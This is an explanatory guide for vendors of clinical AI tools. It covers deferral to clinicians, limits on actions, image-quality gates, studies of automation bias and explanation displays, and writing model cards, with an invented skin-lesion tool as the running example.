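CoDoC defers to the clinician when the clinician's advantage over the model is above zero. The advantage is negative when the model does better. It is calculated from shares of all ill patients and all healthy patients, and the number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much catching disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms.

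Suppose one narrow range of scores contains 5% of all cancers and 4% of all healthy women, and the model raises an alarm for every one of them. Clinicians would catch 80% of those cancers and clear 70% of those healthy women. Deferring to them would miss 1% of all cancers and spare 2.8% of all healthy women a false alarm. With λ at 0.5, the advantage of deferring is 0.009, so CoDoC defers. With λ at 0.8, it is −0.0024, so CoDoC keeps the model's alarm.

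Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists normally read each woman's scans. When CoDoC deferred cases to this double reading, recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, with no fewer cancers found, and the average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. In an American dataset, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with about half the readings, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

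Deferral did not always help. The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial products that detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 percentage points for three of them and gave no significant gain for the two most accurate. Even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases, which gives it an unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing for those two. A vendor can use the same check to find out whether deferral based on the model's score is worth building.

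All these results come from simulations using old records. The radiologists made their decisions during ordinary work, and they might perform differently if they read only the cases that were difficult for a computer. CoDoC still needs a prospective study.

Later work is less encouraging about the basic method. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. A program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone. When it could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38.2% of cases went to a person.

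However, a version of the program given only the name of the disease, without the X-ray, also reached 97.5%. The full program may have learned only who is better at finding each disease. If so, the vendor could replace it with a short fixed list. The study also combined several radiologists' answers into one average reader, so it does not show how well the method would work with any particular radiologist.

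Deferral can also mean waiting for more information. *DoC* (2026) tests a model that follows an emergency conversation and decides at each point whether to name a diagnosis or keep listening. Across 60 conversations, the model was right more often than one clinician after 30% of each conversation (70.0% against 61.7%), but less often at the end (80.0% against 90.0%). These differences are only a rough guide because the comparison used a single clinician and so few conversations.

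Hospitals may be slow to adopt any of these systems. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that many medical workflows are designed only for people and that busy clinicians are reluctant to spend time interacting with AI.

### Limits on action

After the checks, the product may show its result, draft an order for a doctor to sign, or carry out the order itself. A useful test is whether someone can reverse the action before it harms the patient. A receptionist can cancel an unnecessary appointment, but nobody can take back a drug once the patient has swallowed it.

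The vendor should enforce these limits through the software's access rights. A language model may fail to follow an instruction never to sign prescriptions, but it cannot sign one from an account that lacks permission. The vendor could also restrict the account to one patient's record at a time, which would prevent some mix-ups between patients.

Aviation engineers use a similar arrangement called run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM International publishes a standard for it, F3269. A simple, separate monitor watches a complex system and switches to a safe backup when the aircraft approaches a set limit. The automatic ground-avoidance system on American F-16 fighters, for example, predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its designers gave preventing crashes a lower priority than not causing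 harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly.

Medical vendors can copy the separation between monitor and model. The rule that checks a dose should be simple enough to test exhaustively and should not rely on the language model that suggested the dose.

But a medical monitor often has less to measure. The aircraft's system measures height and speed, whereas the skin-lesion tool has no sensor that can show whether a mole it cleared is a melanoma. Medicine also has no standard safe manoeuvre. Blocking an antibiotic protects a patient who is allergic to it but endangers one with sepsis, so the product has to alert someone who can choose another drug.

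### When the product stops working

A missing score must not look like a low one. If the data feed to Epic's Deterioration Index failed, the last score could stay on the screen while the patient got worse. The software should remove an out-of-date score and show staff when the system last worked and which method to use instead, such as calculating the NEWS warning score by hand.

The hospital also needs enough people to take over. In the CoDoC simulation, each woman's scan needed an average of 0.7 readings instead of 2.1. If a screening programme cut its staff to match and the software then failed, the remaining radiologists would have three times their usual work. The vendor and hospital should agree in advance which cases can wait, and practise working without the product.

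### What limits cost patients and staff

Google learned how disruptive an input gate can be when it tried its eye-screening system in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to 10 weeks for an answer, which the new system was meant to give within 10 minutes.

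Google's medical AI rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours.

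Staff tried to get around the system by retaking or editing rejected images, sometimes without success. Editing is particularly dangerous because a brightened photograph might pass the gate without showing the disease any better. The gate should show the nurse what is wrong with the image, and the software should keep the original.

During the study, Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images with the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a journey but used more of the specialists' time. In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image as a safety measure. That is sensible in a trial, but a clinic that did it permanently would lose much of the time the software was meant to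 save.

A clinic can also try to get a result before it refers the patient. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a procedure used for 1,052 patients in primary care. If IDx-DR rejected the first images, staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. A person could also read the images.

#### Refusals that fall unevenly

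Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 4,537 images. The system rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 but 14.9% from younger people. The over-60s made up a third of the sample and more than half the rejections. The researchers suggest this is because older patients have cloudier eyes and pupils that widen less.

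An average answer rate would hide this difference. A vendor should report the rate for each major patient group, and the share of all ill patients in that group whom the product catches. If one group gets many more refusals, the vendor can improve the camera procedure or collect more training images from that group. Loosening the gate for those patients would give them more answers, but the answers might be worse.

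CoDoC did not know patients' ages, but it passed more women over 70 to radiologists because the model's scores were less reliable for them. This recovered much of the accuracy the model had lost, but did not make the combined system better than the radiologist. Deferring more often can therefore help a group, provided its patients do not wait longer for a person to read their scans.

#### Gates that are too tight or too loose

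In the Indian sample, Google's system rejected 947 images and the human graders rejected 596, so the system rejected at least 351 images that the graders could read. Google had made it strict about which images it accepted so that its answers would be more accurate. The system referred every patient with severe disease whose images it graded. A clinic far from the nearest eye hospital might still prefer a looser setting, and Brant and colleagues write that each institution could in principle choose its own.

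An image-quality check can also accept too many images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a product that accepted 99.5% of the 686 eyes photographed. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes unreadable, including 21 with cataracts, but the product rejected only 4. A buyer who saw only the 99.5% acceptance rate might have mistaken it for a strength.

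In a study described by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics, and one of the researchers attributed this partly to user error. Training staff would help a clinic with this problem more than adjusting the product's image-quality check.

A vendor can check its gate setting by having clinicians read random samples of rejected and accepted images. The gate may be too tight if they can read most of the rejected images, and it is too loose if they cannot read many of the accepted ones. The vendor should repeat the check with photographs taken by ordinary staff at their usual pace, because the nurses in Thailand lacked the time and lighting to take better ones.

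## Showing doubt and reasons to the clinician

Limits stop only the cases that a product can recognise as unsuitable or doubtful. In every other case, a clinician reads the result and decides what to do with it. The clinician may over-rely on the product by accepting wrong advice, often through automation bias, or under-rely on it by ignoring correct advice.

Vendors often try to prevent both by displaying the product's reasons or its uncertainty. In experiments, seeing the reasons has often helped clinicians use correct advice but has not reliably protected them from wrong advice. Few experiments have tested displays of uncertainty.

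### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

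| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so the figures are a poor guide to how many errors such products cause. But they show that even very experienced radiologists can be badly misled.

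Trainees may be at greater risk of error when a tool is wrong. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. But the percentages imply that trainees made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion, and trained clinicians only six. Both groups were confident both when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

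Other experiments have found that under-reliance does more harm. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists judge 24 photographs of skin lesions. The dermatologists marked each lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's mark on the same scale, and could then change their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time.

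| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists stuck to a wrong judgement despite correct advice 1,245 times, but abandoned a correct one after wrong advice only 82 times. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, although the AI alone was right in 79% of cases.

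These figures probably overstate the problem, because Küper and colleagues counted marks near the middle of the scale as wrong, even when the dermatologist was undecided. They also set the AI's displayed confidence at random within a narrow range, so dermatologists could not use it to judge which advice to trust.

Radiologists also under-rely on AI. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees, who looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read the scans three times: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer and marks on the scan. Ignoring correct advice hurt performance more than following wrong advice, and people were more likely to ignore correct advice when they were very unsure. The marks reduced under-reliance, especially in difficult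 cases with bleeding.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. They did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. At least a month later, the researchers showed them how accurate they and the AI had been and gave them another set of scans. The feedback did not significantly improve their results.

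Clinicians can trust a product too much or too little, and which is worse depends on how accurate it is compared with them. If it is much more accurate, they lose most by ignoring it. The vendor should therefore measure in its own tests how often correct advice fixes a clinician's error and how often wrong advice creates one.

### Whether reasons help

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran one of the largest trials of explanations. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each patient. They first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw advice from an ordinary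 model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in three others. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps appeared to recover about 2 of the 11 points lost to biased advice, but this could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

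The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study in which Yi and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant explained its diagnosis either by drawing a box around the suspicious area or by showing similar X-rays from earlier patients.

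| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong, though the second difference could be chance. If both figures are taken at face value and p is the share of advice that is right, the box improves overall accuracy when

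7.5 × p > 2.5 × (1 − p), or p > 25%

Almost any product on sale should be right more than a quarter of the time. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and neither explanation did much to keep physicians from following wrong advice. Physicians also agreed with the assistant faster when they saw a box, whether its advice was right or wrong.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more encouraging result from Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI ratings, and finally with ratings and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the rating before making their own judgement, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. The least experienced readers had the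 largest drop, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

The design may have exaggerated the benefit. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after seeing the same mammograms twice and getting some practice with the AI. The errors also came from altering the network's ratings, not from the network itself. If the heatmaps still reflected the original ratings, they may have contradicted the altered ones and given the radiologists a clue that a real mistake would not provide. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps from models that were truly biased did not significantly help.

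Explanations may also add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

#### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can argue for its answer in words, which doctors may find easier to check than a coloured patch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, for 2,020 assessments in all. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

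| Format | GPT-4's first choice right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong first choices followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets doctors find the flaw in an argument. But a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

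The table supports the warning about lists more strongly than the claim about reasoning. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The step-by-step group also got better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason made it more accurate. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but had no significant advantage when they compared only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and Spitzer and colleagues think lists may work better when the model is more accurate.

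A well-written argument can also persuade readers to accept a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from OpenAI's models. Better-argued answers were associated with 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting an incorrect one. In one case, a model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung lining for a sarcoma, and its explanation was so persuasive that four of five readers agreed. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

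A vendor should therefore not count an explanation as a safety control unless it has tested the explanation on the product's own mistakes. The model's written reasoning may not even describe how it reached its answer.

### Whether displaying uncertainty helps

Far fewer trials have tested the effect of displaying uncertainty than the effect of explanations. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that researchers commonly studied how clinicians are influenced by their attitude to AI, their expertise, the AI's explanations and whether the AI is right, but not by displays of uncertainty.

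*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few randomised trials with doctors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a serious error in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

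The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence that warnings about individual cases can help. But the physicians saw all the cues together, so nobody can tell whether the number, the colour or the benchmark figure raised the scores. Half the cases also contained a planted error, so there were far more errors to catch than there would be in a clinic with a good product.

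A product can also withhold doubtful advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Of those who used AI, 125 saw inaccurate predictions and 134 had them withheld. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians' decisions significantly worse than when they worked alone. Withholding them raised accuracy to 55%, which recovered only part of the loss. It also led clinicians new to AI, but not those with experience of it, to leave more of the patients who needed treatment untreated. New users may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. A real product would do worse, because it cannot identify exactly which of its predictions are inaccurate.

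The wording of uncertainty may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a study by Cao and colleagues of people doing a skin cancer screening task. When the AI expressed its uncertainty as a frequency, such as "22 out of 100", participants were better at judging when to rely on it and less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their own opinion. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises work in which vaguely hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate, because they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

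Showing users probabilities has had mixed results. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5 to 60.5% of the time with AI. Adding probabilities, heatmaps or written explanations to the AI's answer did not significantly improve on showing the answer alone. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations written by a language model, but the paper presents this difference as descriptive only. In a small study of blood cell images, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts who saw an uncertainty score still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

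Other studies do not measure whether decisions improved, or cannot isolate the effect of the display:

- In a melanoma study, clinicians were almost as confident in their own diagnosis when the AI said it was uncertain (7.69) as when it said it was confident (7.82), according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*.
- Nine physicians who checked AI outlines of spinal tuberculosis trusted them more and worked faster when they could see the uncertainty, as *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports. Greater trust is an improvement only if the outlines deserved it.
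- *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested a certainty display only together with a heatmap, so its own effect is unknown.

Conformal prediction sets have been studied even less as displays. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how they affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives a reason for caution, since a prediction set is also a list of diagnoses. But their lists always had five entries, whereas a prediction set gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases. Doctors might learn to treat a long set as a warning, but a vendor would have to test that.

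### Designing the screen

These experiments are too few and too varied to identify one best screen, but they support some design choices over others, and a vendor can test the other choices.

#### Words, numbers and colours

Clinicians often ask for uncertainty to be stated in words. In interviews for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), one of four clinicians wanted labels such as "highly confident" and "cautionary", and the numbers hidden. Labels are quick to read, but one doctor may take "cautionary" to mean a 5% risk and another a 40% risk. The vendor can avoid this by pairing each label with a frequency from its tests.

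The vendor should state which group a frequency describes. "In our test, 22 of 100 lesions with this result were melanomas" has only one meaning, whereas "35% confidence" could mean the chance of melanoma, the chance that the tool is right or an uncalibrated number from the network. The vendor has to update the figure if the tool moves to a clinic where melanoma is more or less common.

A green light on a wrong answer can lead the clinician to stop checking. In the earlier example, the product's warnings appear on 60 of its 100 wrong answers. Suppose that clinicians would catch 50 of these errors without any warnings. If the warnings lead them to catch 70% of the 60 errors that carry one but only 10% of the other 40, they catch 42 + 4, or 46. The warnings then make care slightly less safe, even though they appear on most of the errors. Leaving answers without a warning unmarked, instead of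 colouring them green, might reduce this effect.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people treated a language model's uncertainty as a cue to check the answer, not as an exact measure of reliability. Some relied on it less after noticing that the stated certainty did not match the quality of the answers. A badly calibrated display can therefore make users less attentive to a well-calibrated one.

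#### Whether the clinician decides first

Some researchers advise clinicians to record a judgement before they see the AI's. The evidence for this is weak, though the advice seems sensible. In the mammogram study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists without heatmaps followed 36.1% of the altered ratings when they saw the AI's rating first, and switched to 33.9% of them when they saw it after giving their own. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues always decided first and then ignored most of the advice that could have corrected them. When Chen and colleagues showed the AI's prediction at the start, radiologists followed it more, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

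Deciding first therefore makes most sense when clinicians are at least as accurate as the product, or when its errors are especially dangerous. It also gives the hospital a record of what clinicians thought without AI, which it can use to check whether the product is helping. But it adds a step for every patient, which is easier to justify for a suspicious mole than for a routine ward score.

#### When to interrupt

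If the clinician has already recorded a judgement, the product can limit interruptions to cases where its output differs. In the data from Küper and colleagues, either the dermatologist or the AI was right, but not both, in 1,953 of 5,352 cases (36%). The AI was right in 1,384 of those (71%).

A vendor could put that figure into the message: "You and the tool disagree. In testing, the tool was right in 7 of 10 such cases." This is more useful to the doctor than the tool's overall accuracy, which comes mostly from easy cases that both get right. But Küper and colleagues chose the AI's errors at random, so a vendor would need to calculate the figure from its own product's real errors. It should also calculate separate figures for the two kinds of disagreement, because overruling a doctor who wants to refer a patient is much more dangerous than suggesting a referral.

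Asking doctors to reflect on their trust does not seem to be enough. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a study without full randomisation, found that a trust-calibration exercise did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy when they used an AI-generated list of diagnoses. A message about a specific disagreement at least gives the doctor something to check.

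#### What the model did not see

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to know why a model had flagged a finding, how certain it was and where it was likely to fail. They did not need full access to the model's workings.

The vendor can answer part of the last question by listing the information the model lacked. The skin-lesion tool's only input is one photograph, which doesn't show that the mole has doubled in size since spring or that the patient's other moles look quite different. The doctor may know both. The list should include only facts that could change the decision.

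#### Before and after

This invented screen text for the skin-lesion tool applies these choices. The frequencies come from the invented calibration test described earlier.

| Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Melanoma: 35%. Confidence: medium. AI can make mistakes. | Refer to dermatology. In our test, 22 of 100 lesions with this result were melanomas. |
| No alarm | Low risk (0.5%). AI can make mistakes. | No alarm, but this does not rule out melanoma. In our test, 5 of 1,000 lesions with this result were melanomas. Refer if the mole has changed, bleeds or worries you. |
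| No result | Error: invalid image. | No result because the photograph is blurred. This does not mean the mole is harmless. Take another photograph, or refer if you cannot get a sharp one. |
| Under every score | Nothing | Based on one photograph. The tool does not know whether the mole has changed and has not seen the patient's other moles. |

The new alarm replaces the network's raw score of 35% with the frequency that the vendor observed, and drops the word "medium", which did not help the doctor decide anything. The message without an alarm is the longest of those that report a score, because a missed melanoma is the worst error the tool can make and a doctor is most likely to stop looking after a low score.

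The vendor should test the new text against the old on doctors from general practices, with cases that include the tool's real errors. If doctors shown the new text refer more of the melanomas that the tool missed, without referring many more harmless moles, the new text is better. Doctors' opinions of the text cannot replace this test. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues found all three formats about equally helpful, although they did much better with one of them.

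### The workload objection

Every extra line on a screen takes time to read, and doubt can lead to extra tests. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 121 clinicians judged whether remote patients had strep throat. Some used the Centor score, a familiar checklist. Others used an AI model that came with an explanation of either how well it performed or which features had contributed to its prediction.

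The clinicians with AI made better predictions. But they requested confirmatory tests more often for patients whose result was negative, at a rate of 0.45 with performance figures and 0.51 with feature contributions, compared with 0.30 with the Centor score. They also trusted the AI slightly less than the Centor score. The AI's advice was always right in this experiment, so most of the extra tests were probably unnecessary. Some of the difference may have come from using an unfamiliar tool, not from the explanations.

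Showing more information can save time. The physicians who checked outlines of spinal tuberculosis took an average of 38.6 seconds with the uncertainty display and 45.2 seconds without it, perhaps because they could see where to look. Yi and colleagues also found that showing a box on an X-ray saved time compared with showing similar cases. But Gaube and colleagues found that AI advice saved no time, with or without marks on the scan. A display that points to a place or a missing fact seems more likely to save time than one that only reports a general level of doubt.

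A vendor can also design the product to abstain or send the case to another person when it is uncertain, instead of displaying its doubt. The doctor then gets a next step rather than a percentage to interpret. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several ways of combining radiologists with AI. The radiologists' AUC was 0.830 alone, 0.840 when they saw the AI's reading every time, and 0.843 when its reading counted only in uncertain cases. This suggests that a product could interrupt less often without worsening radiologists' performance.

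Clinicians' preferences depend on the reason for the doubt. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs. When the evidence about a patient was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted to see a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the AI to abstain. When the AI lacked the knowledge to judge the case, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted it to abstain. The survey measured opinions rather than outcomes, but the distinction makes sense. A doctor can often settle the first kind of doubt by examining the patient or ordering a test, so it is worth displaying. If the AI displays the second kind, the doctor has to interpret a guess based on little knowledge.

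For the skin-lesion tool, this means showing the frequency when a mole looks borderline, and giving no score when the photograph is unlike anything in the training data. The screen still needs a message in the second case, because the clinicians who saw nothing in place of bad predictions left more patients untreated.

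## Writing the model card, and what the law requires

The screen has room only for facts relevant to one patient. The model card should contain everything else the vendor knows about the product's purpose, tests and failures. A hospital can read the card before buying the product, after each update and when something goes wrong.

Since January 2025, US rules have required a kind of model card for predictive tools in certified health record software. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026, and other laws replace only part of it.

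### Where model cards come from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed that developers release a model card with each trained model. The card would be a page or two long and give the model's intended use, the data behind it and its results for different groups of people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender.

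Sendak and colleagues at Duke University brought the idea into hospitals in 2020 with a one-page "Model Facts" label for a sepsis program, including warnings about when not to use the program. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has since produced its own card. According to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), CHAI introduced the card in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente.

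### A card for the skin-lesion tool

A good entry helps the reader make a decision. A hospital can't act on "Performance may vary in some populations," because that is true of any such product. If the entry reads "We tested nine melanomas on dark skin and the tool flagged eight," the hospital can see that there were too few cases to know how well the tool works for those patients. It can then ask for more data or have a doctor check every such case.

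Counts are better than percentages alone, because eight out of nine and 800 out of 900 are both 89%. The card should also name the exact version tested. A card for version 3.1 is weak evidence about version 3.2 if the vendor retrained the network in between.

This is how the vendor might write the first part of the card. All the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Product | Skin-lesion tool, version 3.2. Card updated 1 December 2026. |
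| Use it for | Helping a general practitioner decide whether to refer an adult with a mole or mark on the skin to a dermatologist, from one photograph taken with a listed phone and lens |
| Do not use it for | Children, marks under nails or inside the mouth, home use or specialist clinics. Do not use it to dismiss a mole that already worries you. |
| Model | A neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. On the same test, with equal numbers of false alarms, our best point score found 170 melanomas and the network found 180. |
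| Training data | 60,000 photographs from 14 clinics, 3% of them showing dark skin |
| Test | 10,400 lesions at 12 general practices that supplied no training data. A biopsy or a year of follow-up settled each diagnosis. |
| Results | The tool scored 10,000 lesions. It flagged 180 of 200 melanomas (90%, 95% confidence interval 85 to 94%) and raised 1,470 false alarms. About one alarm in nine was right. |
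| No result | The tool gave no score for 400 lesions, 8 of them melanomas. Counting these, it flagged 180 of 208 melanomas (87%). |
| Effect on patients | Not studied |

The card includes the "no result" line because IDx-DR's sensitivity looked much better when researchers left out patients without a result. The point-score line follows Rudin's proposal that anyone who introduces an opaque model should also report the accuracy of interpretable ones. A hospital might reasonably decide that finding 10 more melanomas in 10,000 lesions does not justify using a network whose reasoning it cannot follow.

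The second part lists the failure modes:

| What goes wrong | Evidence | What the product does about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs hide melanomas | It flagged 60 of 100 melanomas in blurred photographs and 90 of the same 100 in sharp ones | Rejects about 90% of blurred photographs | One blurred photograph in ten still gets a score |
| It misses pink melanomas | It flagged 12 of 20, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81% | Nothing, because it cannot recognise them | Refer any new or growing pink lump, whatever the score |
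| It misses melanomas under nails | It flagged 10 of 20 | Gives no score when the user selects "nail" | A user who selects "finger" will get a score |
| It treats a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer | Adding a ruler to 500 photographs of harmless moles set off 40 extra false alarms in version 3.1 and 3 in version 3.2 | We retrained the network | We repeat this test for every version |
| Its accuracy on dark skin is unknown | It flagged 8 of 9 melanomas, so the true rate could be as low as 52% | Shows a message with the score | We are collecting more cases |
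| A phone update changes how the camera processes pictures | Not tested | Blocks phone software that we have not listed | Staff may have to wait for us to test an update |
| Doctors trust a wrong "no alarm" | In a simulated clinic, doctors caught 6 of 20 melanomas that the tool had missed | Warns that no alarm does not rule out melanoma | Most of the tool's misses got past the doctor |

The third column shows which failures the hospital has to handle itself. The tool cannot recognise a pink melanoma, so the only protection is a doctor who knows about the problem. A vendor that left this row out because it had no fix would be hiding the failure its customers most need to know about.

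The ruler row describes a failure that the vendor has mostly fixed. It stays on the card because later training could bring the problem back, and because a hospital still using version 3.1 needs to know about it.

The last part lists the claims that the vendor declines to make:

- We do not claim that a result without an alarm rules out melanoma. The tool missed 20 of the 200 melanomas it scored.
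- We do not claim that the tool works equally well on all skin colours. We have too few cases to know.
- We do not claim that the tool leads to earlier treatment or saves lives. Nobody has followed patients to find out.
- We do not claim that the tool is as accurate as a dermatologist. We have not compared them on the same patients.

Few companies would volunteer such a list, but it prevents misunderstandings that accurate figures alone do not. A buyer who reads "90% of melanomas" may assume that someone has shown that patients benefit. The sales team can also check an advertisement against the list before a regulator examines it, as one did with Pieces Technologies' advertising.

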